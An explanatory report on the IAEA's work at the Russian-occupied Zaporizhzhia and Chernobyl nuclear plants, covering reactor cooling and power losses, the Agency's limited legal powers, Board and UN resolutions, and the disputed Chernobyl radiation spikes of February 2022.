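# The IAEA at the occupied Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl nuclear plants

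## What are the two plants and what is the IAEA?

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia nuclear plants in the first nine days of the full-scale invasion of 2022. Chernobyl, in the north, where a reactor exploded in 1986, no longer produces electricity. The troops left it after five weeks. Zaporizhzhia, in the south-east, is the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, and Russia still holds it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), which has sent experts to both plants, is a UN-related body in Vienna that verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material and advises states on nuclear safety. In its documents, the IAEA spells the names Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya, and often shortens the second to ZNPP.

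### Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia has six reactors, which entered commercial operation between 1985 and 1996 and have a combined capacity of 5.7 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). In 2020 they supplied more than a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. All six are VVER-1000s, a Soviet design of pressurised-water reactor. Pumps drive water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water heats a separate loop of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine.

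Each reactor sits inside a containment, a thick concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material in an accident. The containment also holds a deep pool of water for spent fuel, which is used fuel removed from the core. After up to five years, the spent fuel goes to dry casks elsewhere on the site. The pools hold more fuel than their designers first intended. Asia Times, drawing on a 2017 Ukrainian government report, noted that operators had packed the storage racks more tightly, which adds to the heat the cooling system must remove.

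The Zaporizhzhia plant stands on the southern bank of the Dnipro, beside the town of Enerhodar, where most of its staff live. Ukraine holds the opposite bank, which puts the reactors on the front line. This stretch of the river was a reservoir until June 2023, when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam downstream emptied it. The plant now draws cooling water from 11 groundwater wells. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the wells an interim solution in June 2025 and ruled out restarting the reactors while the fighting still endangered the site, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

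Russian armoured vehicles reached the Zaporizhzhia plant late on 3 March 2022 and fought its Ukrainian defenders into the night. The IAEA's *Update 10* (2022) relayed Ukraine's first report of shelling and a fire that had not affected "essential" equipment. Five hours later, the IAEA's *Update 11* (2022) announced that Russian forces had taken control of the site. A projectile had hit a training building close to one of the reactors, and two people were reported injured. Ukraine reported no release of radioactive material. The regular staff were still running the plant but could not yet reach every part of it to check the safety systems.

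Unit 4 was running at 60 per cent of capacity that morning. Unit 1 was down for maintenance, operators had just shut down Units 2 and 3, and Units 5 and 6 were in reserve at low power. It later emerged that the fighting had also damaged a laboratory, an administrative building and Unit 6's transformer, which staff repaired within days. The IAEA had no staff at the plant, and would have none there for another six months, so all of this information came from Ukraine.

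Ukrainian staff kept some of the reactors generating electricity through the spring and summer of 2022, under the command of the occupying forces. The last one stopped on 11 September, and none has produced electricity for the grid since.

### Why a stopped reactor still needs electricity

A working reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and nobody can switch it off. If cooling stops, the water around the fuel warms up and eventually boils off. The exposed fuel can then overheat, burst its metal cladding and melt.

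The pumps that move the water need electricity. A shut-down plant still needs cooling, but Jessica Lovering of the Good Energy Collective, a pro-nuclear policy group, said in Popular Science's *Why do nuclear power plants need electricity to stay safe?* that it needs "a lot less cooling" than a running one. The pumps for the spent-fuel pools use much less power than those for the reactors, and the pools can withstand a short power cut.

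A plant normally takes this electricity from the national grid (off-site power), but a running reactor can keep supplying its own plant after losing the grid. Zaporizhzhia's Unit 6 did this on 25 August 2022, when the power lines failed, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). All six reactors are now stopped, so the plant depends more on outside lines than it did before the war. Rostampour (2026), in *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*, counted ten such lines before the invasion and one in working order in September 2026. The remaining line is the 330-kilovolt (kV) Ferosplavna-1, originally a backup. The main line, the 750 kV Dniprovska, has been out of service since 24 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026).

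When every outside power line fails, which engineers call a loss of off-site power, emergency diesel generators start automatically. Zaporizhzhia has about 20 of them, and in 2022 each had enough fuel for ten days. The plant also had six smaller mobile generators, one per reactor, which staff could connect in about an hour. Diesel generators can cover a blackout of hours or days, but they are poorly suited to a long war because they wear out with use and need fuel deliveries.

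During the 28th such loss, on 25 November 2026, four standby generators started as designed. Operators later turned two of them off and cut the heating on the site to save diesel. They also stopped every pump that removes heat from the reactors, and ran cooling pumps only for the spent-fuel pools of Units 1 and 6. Coolant temperatures stayed within normal limits but rose slowly, so staff would have to restart pumps from time to time, World Nuclear News reported.

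Few operators would have tried stopping the pumps in 2022. That September, EU Reporter explained that pumps must keep moving water through the core even when a reactor is in cold shutdown. After four years of decay, the fuel gives off so much less heat that operators can stop the pumps for a while, but not indefinitely.

In cold shutdown, a reactor's coolant is below boiling point and at low pressure. In hot shutdown there is also no chain reaction, but operators keep the coolant hot and pressurised so that the unit can supply steam. Zaporizhzhia kept at least one reactor in hot shutdown from October 2022, to heat Enerhodar and treat liquid radioactive waste, until 13 April 2024, when the last of them, Unit 4, moved to cold shutdown, as the IAEA had recommended for some time. If cooling fails, operators have several more days before the fuel is at risk in cold shutdown than in hot shutdown,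 and the reactor needs less water in the meantime.

### Chernobyl, and why its hazards differ

Chernobyl is near the border with Belarus. An explosion destroyed Unit 4 in 1986, and Soviet authorities evacuated the surrounding area, known as the Exclusion Zone. Units 1 to 3 kept generating electricity for years, until Ukraine closed them under an agreement with the G7 governments and the European Commission. Units 5 and 6 never started up.

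Chernobyl still holds a very large amount of old radioactive material. Spent fuel from the closed reactors sits in two facilities, an older one with water pools and a newer one designed to keep more than 21,000 fuel assemblies in double-walled canisters for at least a century. There are also plants that treat radioactive waste and many places where earlier crews buried it. Another building in the Zone is a central store for spent fuel from three other Ukrainian power plants.

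The ruin of Chernobyl's Unit 4 stands inside a concrete sarcophagus that Soviet workers built in haste. A movable steel arch, the New Safe Confinement, covers both. It is 110 metres high and 257 metres wide, according to *Making Chornobyl safe*, a guide by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which manages the international funds for the site. The arch keeps radioactive dust in and shelters the cranes that are meant to take the sarcophagus apart.

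A drone strike on 14 February 2025 damaged the arch badly enough to stop both. The drone tore a hole of about 15 square metres, and firefighters had to cut more than 340 other openings to reach the smouldering layers inside. Martin Gajdos of the IAEA said afterwards that the arch could not perform its confinement function, though measured radiation had not changed (World Nuclear News, *Chernobyl shelter repairs*). The EBRD expects repairs to cost at least €500 million.

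The two sites react very differently to a power cut. Chernobyl lost outside power for five days in March 2022, during the occupation. This disrupted radiation monitoring, ventilation and normal lighting, but the IAEA found no critical effect on essential safety functions. The fuel had been cooling for decades, and the water in its pools could absorb the remaining heat without electricity. The danger at Chernobyl comes instead from anything that could release old contamination, such as fire, an explosion or slow corrosion.

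Zaporizhzhia's fuel is younger than Chernobyl's and gives off much more heat, and the chief worry is a long failure of cooling. The nearest precedent is Fukushima in 2011, where a tsunami knocked out the power supply and fuel melted in three reactors that had already shut down. A repeat of the 1986 Chernobyl accident is not the concern, because that reactor ran out of control at power and had no full containment, whereas the Zaporizhzhia units have containments and have been idle since 2022. Rostampour wrote that by September 2026 the plant had suffered neither a radioactive release nor a loss of reactor cooling.

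### The IAEA

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its member states meet once a year as the General Conference, which approves the budget and passes resolutions. Between meetings, a Board of Governors of 35 member states makes most decisions. The Secretariat is the Agency's staff, including the inspectors and engineers who travel to nuclear sites. The Director General heads the Secretariat and is appointed by the Board with the Conference's approval. Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since December 2019.

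On 2 March 2022, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi gave the Board of Governors a list of seven conditions for nuclear safety and security in an armed conflict, now known as the Seven Pillars. The next day, the Board adopted a resolution that deplored Russia's actions and asked him to monitor Ukraine's nuclear sites and report back. Agency staff have been stationed at Zaporizhzhia since 1 September 2022, in a rotating team called the IAEA Support and Assistance Mission to Zaporizhzhya (ISAMZ). In September 2024, the General Conference called on Russia to give the team all the access it needed at the plant until Ukraine regained control (IAEA, 2025).

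Grossi has also been running for UN Secretary-General. He came second of seven candidates in the Security Council's straw poll of 30 October 2026, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Russia can block any candidate because it is one of the Council's five permanent members.

The Agency does two kinds of work in Ukraine, each on a different legal basis. One is safeguards, which are required by treaty. Ukraine's comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges it to account for its nuclear material and to let inspectors verify that none has gone into weapons. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they can count and measure, and use seals and cameras between visits. In its first months of wartime reporting, the Agency found no sign of diversion.

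The IAEA's safety work is mostly advisory, including most of what it has done at Zaporizhzhia. It publishes safety standards that its member states agree on by consensus. Many states write these standards into their own law, but the operator and the national regulator remain responsible for a plant's safety. After its first visit to Zaporizhzhia, the IAEA recommended an end to the shelling and the removal of military vehicles from places where they could hamper safety systems, but it had no means of making either army comply.

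### The operators and the regulators

Every nuclear plant has an operator, which runs it, and a regulator, which licenses and inspects it. Zaporizhzhia has two organisations claiming each role.

Zaporizhzhia's lawful operator is Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, which also runs the country's three other working nuclear power plants. A separate state enterprise runs Chernobyl. The lawful regulator is the State Nuclear Regulatory Inspectorate of Ukraine (SNRIU). It suspended inspections at Zaporizhzhia in April 2022 because its inspectors could not work there, and has since had to oversee the plant from a distance. It has ordered all six units to remain in cold shutdown.

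In practice, Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, controls the plant. At least 11 of its representatives were on the site by 13 March 2022. Russia later declared the plant its property, a claim the IAEA refused to recognise in a resolution (IAEA, 2023). Rostekhnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, still acted on the claim by issuing ten-year operating licences for Unit 1 in December 2025 and Unit 2 in February 2026.

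The duplication extends even to public announcements. When outside power returned on 5 December 2026, Energoatom announced that the plant was back on Ukraine's grid, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026). The plant's Russian-controlled management issued its own statement on Telegram, which appears in New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026). The repair had depended on a local ceasefire, a short halt in the fighting around the damaged line. It was the ninth the IAEA had brokered, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

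### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Russian forces seize the Chernobyl site |
| 2 March 2022 | Grossi sets out the Seven Pillars |
| 4 March 2022 | Russian forces seize Zaporizhzhia |
| 31 March 2022 | Russian forces leave Chernobyl |
| 1 September 2022 | The first IAEA team reaches Zaporizhzhia |
| 11 September 2022 | The last working reactor at Zaporizhzhia stops |
| 30 May 2023 | Grossi presents the Five Principles, rules of conduct for protecting Zaporizhzhia, to the UN Security Council |
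| 6 June 2023 | The Kakhovka dam collapses |
| 13 April 2024 | All six Zaporizhzhia reactors are in cold shutdown |
| 14 February 2025 | A drone hits the New Safe Confinement at Chernobyl |
| 24 March 2026 | Zaporizhzhia loses its main power line, the Dniprovska |
| 5 December 2026 | Outside power returns to Zaporizhzhia under a ninth local ceasefire |

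## What legal powers did the IAEA have at an occupied plant?

The IAEA's only binding right at Zaporizhzhia is to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Ukraine, not Russia, granted that right by treaty, although Russian soldiers control the plant's gates. The Agency's safety work there depends on Ukraine's request and Russia's permission. Other treaties bear on the plant's safety, and one directly restricts attacks on it, but none lets the IAEA compel either army to do anything.

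### The IAEA Statute

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, binds Russia and Ukraine as members. Article III lets the IAEA write safety standards and apply them to a country's nuclear activities "at the request of a State". It also obliges the IAEA to respect its members' sovereign rights. The IAEA therefore cannot send a safety mission to a country that refuses one. Ukraine asked for help after the invasion, and that request is the legal basis for the safety experts' work at its plants.

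The Statute has no clause on armed attacks. In 2009 the General Conference declared that attacking or threatening a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, international law and the Statute, but governments still disagree about whether it violates the Statute. According to a Russian statement published by Iran Watch, the United States circulated an unofficial paper in 2025 saying that the Statute does not prohibit such attacks. The dispute was about Iran, and Russia was co-sponsoring an Iranian draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. The American reading is hard to dispute on the Statute's wording alone.

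The General Conference can suspend the membership rights of a state that persistently violates the Statute, if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the states voting agree. Abstentions do not count, so the majorities behind the Conference's resolutions on Ukraine (69 to 6 in 2023) would have been large enough. But many states that will criticise Russia might not vote to suspend it, and suspension would not give the IAEA any more access to the plant.

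### Ukraine's safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol

Ukraine's comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1998, requires accounting and inspections for all nuclear material in peaceful use on Ukraine's territory or under its control. The Additional Protocol, in force since 2006, widens what Ukraine must report. It also lets inspectors go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection.

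If a state obstructs this work, the Board can find that the Agency is unable to rule out diversion and report the matter to the UN Security Council. At Zaporizhzhia, this procedure would apply to Ukraine, which is obliged to provide access but cannot do so while Russia occupies the plant. Russia could provide access, but it is not a party to the agreement.

The agreement is also narrow. It entitles an inspector to count fuel assemblies, but not to test a diesel generator or ask who is giving orders in the control room.

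### The two nuclear conventions

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil nuclear power plants on land, and both Russia and Ukraine are parties. Each party must maintain a regulator separate from the nuclear industry, license its plants, make the licence holder responsible for safety and prepare for emergencies. The only enforcement is peer review, in which governments submit reports and question one another at a meeting held roughly every three years. The meeting can embarrass a government but has no power to penalise it. The EU wanted the April 2026 meeting to take up the attacks on Ukraine's grid, according to its speech to the Board, *EU Statement on Item 6* (EEAS, 2026).

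The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments extended to nuclear facilities in 2005, requires its parties to guard against theft and sabotage and to prosecute offenders. Russia and Ukraine have both accepted the amended version. The convention excludes the actions of armed forces in an armed conflict, which the law of war governs. Artillery fire that destroys a plant's power cable in battle therefore falls outside the convention, even though a saboteur who cut the same cable would be committing a crime under it. Another clause makes clear that the exclusion does not authorise force against nuclear facilities, but the clause does not prohibit such force either.

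### Article 56

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". The protocol is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds both Russia and Ukraine. Even if one of these sites is otherwise a legitimate military target, an army may not attack it where the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe losses among civilians. The same rule covers other military targets at or near the station.

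A nuclear station loses this protection only if all three of these conditions hold:

- it supplies electric power;
- that power is in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations";
- an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

Zaporizhzhia has supplied no power since September 2022, so an attacker could not meet the first condition. Excluding the plant from Article 56 because it no longer generates electricity would defeat the article's purpose, which is to prevent a release, since the fuel is still there. The argument for exclusion is stronger at Chernobyl, which closed permanently in 2000. Article 56 does not mention stores of spent fuel or buried waste, so Chernobyl probably has only the general protection that the law of war gives to civilian objects.

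Soldiers and military vehicles inside Zaporizhzhia are military targets, but Article 56 protects them too if striking them may cause a radioactive release with severe civilian losses. They lose that protection if they give regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. A battery that regularly fired across the river from beside a reactor would meet the first condition. Ukraine would still have to show that it had no other feasible way to stop the firing, and it would have to take every practical precaution against a release. Troops who only guard the site would keep their protection. Article 56 does not forbid a small drone strike on a lorry far from any safety equipment if the strike could not cause a release, but the ordinary rules on civilian harm would still apply.

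Russia's own duty under the article is weak. The parties must "endeavour to avoid" placing military targets near a nuclear station, and they may put up defences there if the weapons can only repel an attack on the plant. Anti-drone guns might qualify, but rocket artillery would not. The article also does not forbid an army from occupying a plant if it can do so without an attack that risks a release of radioactive material.

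Article 56 also does not clearly protect the plant's weakest point, a substation many kilometres away that the reactors depend on for cooling. The substation is not part of the station, and it is not clearly "in the vicinity".

The IAEA has no role in enforcing Article 56 of the protocol. A commander who violates the article knowing that the attack will cause excessive civilian losses commits a war crime, and every party to the protocol must prosecute or extradite him. The protocol also provides for a fact-finding commission, but Russia withdrew its standing acceptance of the commission's authority in 2019.

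### The resolutions

Since March 2022 the IAEA's Board, its General Conference and the UN General Assembly have all passed resolutions that bear on the plants. Their instructions to the Agency's staff are effective: Grossi's regular reports on Ukraine exist because the Board asked for them. Their demands on Russia are recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. These are the main ones:

| Date | Body | For–against–abstained | Main point | What followed |
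|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | Board | 26–2–5 | Russia to stop all actions at nuclear sites | Russian forces took Zaporizhzhia the next day |
| 15 September 2022 | Board | 26–2–7 | An end to the occupation of Zaporizhzhia | Russia stayed |
| 12 October 2022 | UN General Assembly | 143–5–35 | Russia's annexation of four regions is invalid | Russia kept its claim |
| 17 November 2022 | Board | 24–2–7 | No recognition of Russian ownership of the plant | Russia kept its claim |
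| 28 September 2023 | General Conference | 69–6–33 | Withdrawal of troops and return of the plant | Russia stayed |
| 7 March 2024 | Board | 20–2–12 | Urgent withdrawal of unauthorised personnel | Russia stayed |
| 11 July 2024 | UN General Assembly | 99–9–60 | All parties to observe the Seven Pillars and Five Principles | A year later, six of the seven pillars were wholly or partly compromised at Zaporizhzhia |
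| 20 September 2024 | General Conference | 65 for | Unrestricted access for the IAEA team | Restrictions continued |
| 12 December 2024 | Board | 22 for | No attacks on substations that supply nuclear plants | Strikes damaged several |
| 24 February 2025 | UN General Assembly | 93–18–65 | An end to attacks on critical energy infrastructure | Attacks continued |
| 18 September 2025 | General Conference | 62–7–46 | Withdrawal of troops and return of the plant | Russia stayed |
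| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | 97–8–39 | Cooperation on Chernobyl, including its damaged arch | In March 2026 the arch still could not do its main job |
| 5 March 2026 | Board | 20–4–10 | Attacks on nuclear plants' outside power are a direct threat to safety | Zaporizhzhia's total power losses rose from 12 to 26 by September |
| September 2026 | General Conference | 63 for | Demilitarisation and return of the plant | Russia refused to carry out any of it |

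Russia has met none of the demands to leave Zaporizhzhia (Ukrinform, *IAEA adopts resolution calling on Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhzhia NPP*). Its troops left Chernobyl four weeks after the Board's first resolution, but they left as part of the army's retreat from the whole Kyiv region. Russia has partly complied on access to Zaporizhzhia, letting the IAEA team live on the site but limiting what the team can see.

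Board support for resolutions on Zaporizhzhia has fallen. In September 2022, only Russia and China voted against and seven members abstained, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA demands Russian exit from Zaporizhzhia* (2022). By March 2024, yes votes had fallen from 26 to 20 and abstentions had risen to twelve, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia*. Turnover may explain part of the change, because most of the Board's 35 seats rotate.

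Support in the General Conference, where every member has a vote, has been steadier. Energoatom's *IAEA General Conference adopted resolution on immediate return of Zaporizhzhya nuclear power* reports 69 yes votes in 2023, 112.ua's *IAEA demands de-occupation of ZNPP and its return under Ukraine's control* reports 65 in 2024, and Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA urges Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhia* reports 62 in 2025. Abstentions changed more, rising from 33 to 46 over those two years.

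The attacks on the grid led to a new kind of resolution. Davenport's *IAEA Board Discusses Nuclear Safety in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Board held an extraordinary meeting on 30 January 2026, at the request of the Netherlands, after repeated Russian strikes on Ukraine's energy system. On 5 March the Board adopted a resolution, introduced by Canada and the Netherlands, that called attacks on the outside power supply of nuclear plants a direct threat to nuclear safety. According to Internazionale's *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine's power grid* (2026), the wording was weaker than in earlier texts. South Africa, which had abstained in September 2022, voted in favour.

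In March 2026, the United States voted against a Board resolution on Ukraine for the first time, alongside Russia, China and Niger. It told the Board that it still supported the IAEA's work in Ukraine but considered the resolution unnecessary and unhelpful to peace, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US joins Russia in opposing condemnation of attacks on Ukraine's energy sector* (2026). The United States had also opposed the General Assembly's Chernobyl resolution in December 2025 and abstained on another Ukraine text on 24 February 2026, Bulin noted in *Reuters*. Ukrainska Pravda called the March resolution the Board's seventh on Ukraine, although the IAEA listed only five up to September 2025.

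The latest resolution, which the General Conference passed in September 2026 with 63 votes in favour, called for the plant's demilitarisation and return to Ukrainian control, according to UNN's *Резолюцію щодо ядерної безпеки України підтримали 63 країни* (2026). Russia's mission in Vienna announced that the same Conference had failed to adopt any of its five traditional resolutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The Ukraine resolution appears to be separate from those five.

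### Why the Security Council cannot enforce them

Only the UN Security Council could make these demands binding. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and all UN members must comply with its decisions. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and Russia, as a permanent member, can veto it.

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. This requirement does not extend to Chapter VII, so Russia can lawfully veto measures against itself. On 30 September 2022, it vetoed a draft resolution that condemned its annexation of Ukrainian territory. Ten states voted in favour and four abstained.

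Under the safeguards procedure, the Board's strongest step is also to report to the Security Council, where Russia can veto enforcement measures. The General Assembly can meet when the Council is deadlocked, as it has repeatedly over Ukraine, but it can only recommend action. States can impose their own sanctions, but no IAEA or General Assembly resolution obliges them to.

### Russia's legal case and the reply to it

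Russia claims the Zaporizhzhia plant as its own. It declared the surrounding region part of Russia in autumn 2022, and President Vladimir Putin then ordered his government to take the plant into federal ownership. Moscow therefore considers a call to return the plant an attack on Russian sovereignty, according to Online.UA's *Russia calls IAEA resolution on Zaporizhzhia NPP's return to Ukraine*.

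Russia also argues that the IAEA is a technical body with no right to rule on territory. Mikhail Ulyanov, its ambassador in Vienna, told the news agency Tass in March 2024 that the states behind the Board's resolution had exceeded the Agency's mandate. The Foreign Ministry called the Conference's 2026 resolution legally and politically void, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной* (2026). The ministry said most delegations had either declined to support the text or not voted. It also accused Ukraine of attacking the plant and promised that Russia would keep protecting it.

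Russia's claim to own the plant is the weakest part of this case. The UN Charter forbids states to take territory by force, and 143 states voted in October 2022 to treat the annexation as invalid. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupying army also only administers the other state's public property and must respect local law unless "absolutely prevented". Control of the plant therefore gives Russia duties towards it but not ownership. Ukraine's licences remain the lawful ones, whatever permits the Russian regulator has since issued.

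The IAEA Statute does not authorize the Board to settle borders or order troops out of a building, but it lets the General Conference discuss any matter within the Agency's field and make recommendations. Control of a nuclear power plant is surely such a matter. The IAEA also has to decide whose plant it is before it can apply safeguards there.

Russia is correct that 63 states are roughly a third of the Agency's members. But the Conference decides by a majority of those voting for or against, and a state that abstains has not endorsed Russia's claim.

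### One owner, two permissions

On 17 November 2022, the IAEA's Board of Governors refused to recognise Russia's attempt to take ownership of the Zaporizhzhia plant, and this became the Agency's position. The Agency also complies with the UN General Assembly's resolution on the annexation, according to the IAEA report of September 2025. It treats the plant as Ukrainian in its documents, and the plant's nuclear material falls under Ukraine's safeguards agreement.

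If the IAEA accepted the plant as Russian, it would have the right to inspect the fuel only if Russia offered the plant for safeguards. Russia is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement covers only the facilities it chooses to offer.

Recognition does not give the Agency physical access to the plant, though. The Agency needs Ukraine's consent because Ukraine is the lawful authority and its army holds one side of the front. It also needs Russia's consent because Russian forces hold the plant. On 3 June 2025, for example, Grossi met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv. Three days later he met Alexey Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, in the Russian city of Kaliningrad, where they discussed, among other things, how to replace the IAEA team at Zaporizhzhia safely.

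That summer the IAEA rotated its teams on schedule at Chernobyl and at Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants, which staff could reach without crossing a front line. Rotations at Zaporizhzhia ran late. The IAEA attributed the delay to military activity, not to a refusal by either side, but its teams could cross the front safely only if both armies held their fire.

Either Russia or Ukraine can also stop a repair. Both had to agree to the ceasefire that let crews repair the power line in December 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026).

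## What did the IAEA do at Chernobyl?

The IAEA had nobody at Chernobyl during the five weeks that Russian troops held it in 2022. It followed events from Vienna, mostly through Ukraine's nuclear regulator. Its first experts reached the site on 26 April, almost four weeks after the troops left. A small IAEA team has lived there since January 2023. The team was there when drones hit the arch over Unit 4 in 2025 and a store of spent fuel in 2026.

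### Five weeks without anyone on site

At 6.41 a.m. on 24 February 2022, the duty manager of the IAEA's emergency centre learned that the Ukrainian regulator, the SNRIU, had reported Russian troops at Chernobyl. Later that day, Ukraine told the Agency that Russian forces had taken over every facility there. The emergency centre called in extra staff and was in daily contact with the SNRIU from then on. Its published updates relied mainly on information from the SNRIU, as the IAEA acknowledged in its first summary report that April.

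At first the SNRIU could reach the plant, and it told the IAEA that staff were working under "supervision" and had not carried out any operations with nuclear material since the invasion. About three weeks into the occupation, the SNRIU reported that it had lost contact with the site. After that, information from the control room went through senior plant managers outside the Zone to the SNRIU, then to the IAEA, and then to the public. Direct communication between the plant and the SNRIU did not resume until mid-April, according to the IAEA's *Update 58*.

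The IAEA's most persistent worry was the staff. The shift on duty when the troops arrived could not go home, and 211 technicians and guards had to live at the plant. After two weeks, the regulator told the IAEA that it was also concerned about food. Exhaustion made mistakes more likely, and Grossi repeatedly warned that the staff's situation violated one of the Seven Pillars, the safety conditions he had set out on 2 March.

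A new shift arrived from Slavutych, where many of the workers live, on 20–21 March to relieve the staff. Within days, the IAEA relayed media reports of Russian troops in and around Slavutych, whose presence threatened the next change of shift. That change took another three weeks. By then the Russians had gone, but the fighting had destroyed bridges in the area, so the workers travelled by boat. Grossi had publicly pressed for the staff to be relieved, but it is unknown whether his appeals influenced the Russian commanders.

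### The power cut of March 2022

Chernobyl lost all outside power on 9 March. The Daily Beast's *Chernobyl Blackout Won't Pump Radiation Across Europe, Says Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister warned that the backup generators would run out in 48 hours, making "radiation leaks imminent". It also reports other Ukrainian warnings of a radioactive cloud over Europe. The IAEA disagreed, saying on Twitter that the power loss violated a key safety principle but that it saw "no critical impact on safety" in this case, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over situation at Chernobyl*.

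The IAEA correctly worked out from Vienna that the storage pool would keep the fuel cool without pumps. It could do this because it already knew the size of the pool and the age of the fuel, the youngest of which had been cooling for more than 21 years.

The IAEA's first reassurance was too broad in one respect. The Daily Beast quoted the Agency as saying that the severed power line did not supply safety-related equipment, but the Agency's April report described diesel generators powering systems important to safety at both of the site's spent-fuel stores and at the New Safe Confinement. The fuel would not have overheated without these systems.

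Ukrainian crews repaired one of the two damaged lines, and outside power returned on 14 March. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant switched off its diesel generators the same day, about three days after the foreign minister's deadline.

### The missing safeguards data

The IAEA also lost data from its monitoring systems at Chernobyl, which send information to Vienna so that inspectors can check remotely that nuclear material has not moved. Grossi said the transmissions stopped on 27 February, according to NucNet (2022). They were still missing on 5 April, although data from Ukraine's other nuclear plants was arriving, according to the IAEA's *Update 43* (2022).

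The break lasted about two months. While Russian troops held the site, the IAEA had no independent way to check whether anyone had moved or taken nuclear material. The SNRIU had reported no such activity in the first days, and the break itself was not evidence of any.

### The radiation spikes of 24–25 February

Some of the information from Ukraine was probably wrong. On 25 February, the IAEA passed on a report from the SNRIU that radiation in the Exclusion Zone had risen to as much as 9.46 microsieverts an hour, compared with a natural background of around 0.1 in most places. A microsievert is a millionth of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Specialists at Ecocenter, the Ukrainian state enterprise that runs the detectors, thought heavy military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil.

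The IAEA accepted the readings and considered them too low to endanger the public. Grossi also repeated the explanation for them, telling reporters at Chernobyl on 26 April that the Russians' heavy equipment had raised levels at times, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Radiation level at Chornobyl NPP normal*.

Few people had checked whether vehicles could have done this. For *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (2022), Wood, Beresford and colleagues collected the readings from a public website on 3 March and found spikes at 39 of the 66 working detectors. Some were about ten times higher than the figure the SNRIU had first given. The largest rises, of 62 to 90 microsieverts an hour, were on the power plant's grounds and were 12 to 38 times the normal level. At Ladyzhychi, about 30 kilometres away on the other side of the Pripyat river, the reading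 reached 576 times normal.

Wood and colleagues then calculated the most that airborne soil could add. They modelled a detector one metre above the ground, measuring gamma rays from caesium-137 in the top ten centimetres of soil within a radius of 50 metres. They first worked out how much of this radiation reaches the detector when the soil is undisturbed, allowing for distance and for the soil and air in between. They then assumed that vehicles threw the top three centimetres of soil across the whole circle into the air, to a height of two metres, and that it stayed there for an hour, in a cloud thicker than any real dust storm.

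In the model, the reading rose to only 2.2 times normal, or three times for a detector on a concrete base, even if the dust blocked none of the radiation. When the model allowed for the dust blocking some of the radiation, the reading did not rise. The 55 detectors that came back online between 28 February and 2 March showed normal levels, although convoys were probably still crossing the Zone.

The model assumes that contamination is spread evenly around each detector. A lump of unusually radioactive soil beside a detector could raise its reading, but this is very unlikely to have happened at dozens of detectors within two days, including three outside the Zone.

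A leak from the plant does not fit the readings either. Radiation from a leak would have been strongest near its source and spread with the wind, but the first detector to peak was about 17 kilometres east of the plant, and detectors with high readings were scattered among others with normal ones. Wood and colleagues thought it more plausible that military activity had disrupted the wireless signals between the detectors and their base station in Chernobyl town. A detector in Slavutych with a cable connection showed no spike, which supports their explanation.

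The evidence for the wireless explanation is weak, though. All the detectors that showed no spike were offline during the highest peaks, on the morning of 25 February, so nobody knows what they would have recorded. It is also unclear why poor reception would produce a high reading instead of a missing one.

The case against the soil explanation is much stronger than the case for any alternative. The IAEA still gave the soil explanation in its report of 28 April, about three weeks after Wood and colleagues finished their paper. But its reassurance to the public was sound, because there was no hazard if the readings were false, and even if they were real, an hour beside the worst-affected detector would have given a person about as much radiation as five weeks of natural background.

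### The missions of spring 2022

The IAEA's first team, led by Grossi, reached Chernobyl on 26 April. It was sent to deliver equipment, measure radiation and restore safeguards monitoring, according to the IAEA's *Update 65* (2022). The remote transmissions were working again by the time Grossi returned to Vienna two days later.

Drone footage in early April appeared to show trenches that Russian soldiers had dug in contaminated ground, and there were reports that some of them had received high doses of radiation. Modern Power Systems noted at the time that the IAEA could not confirm these reports.

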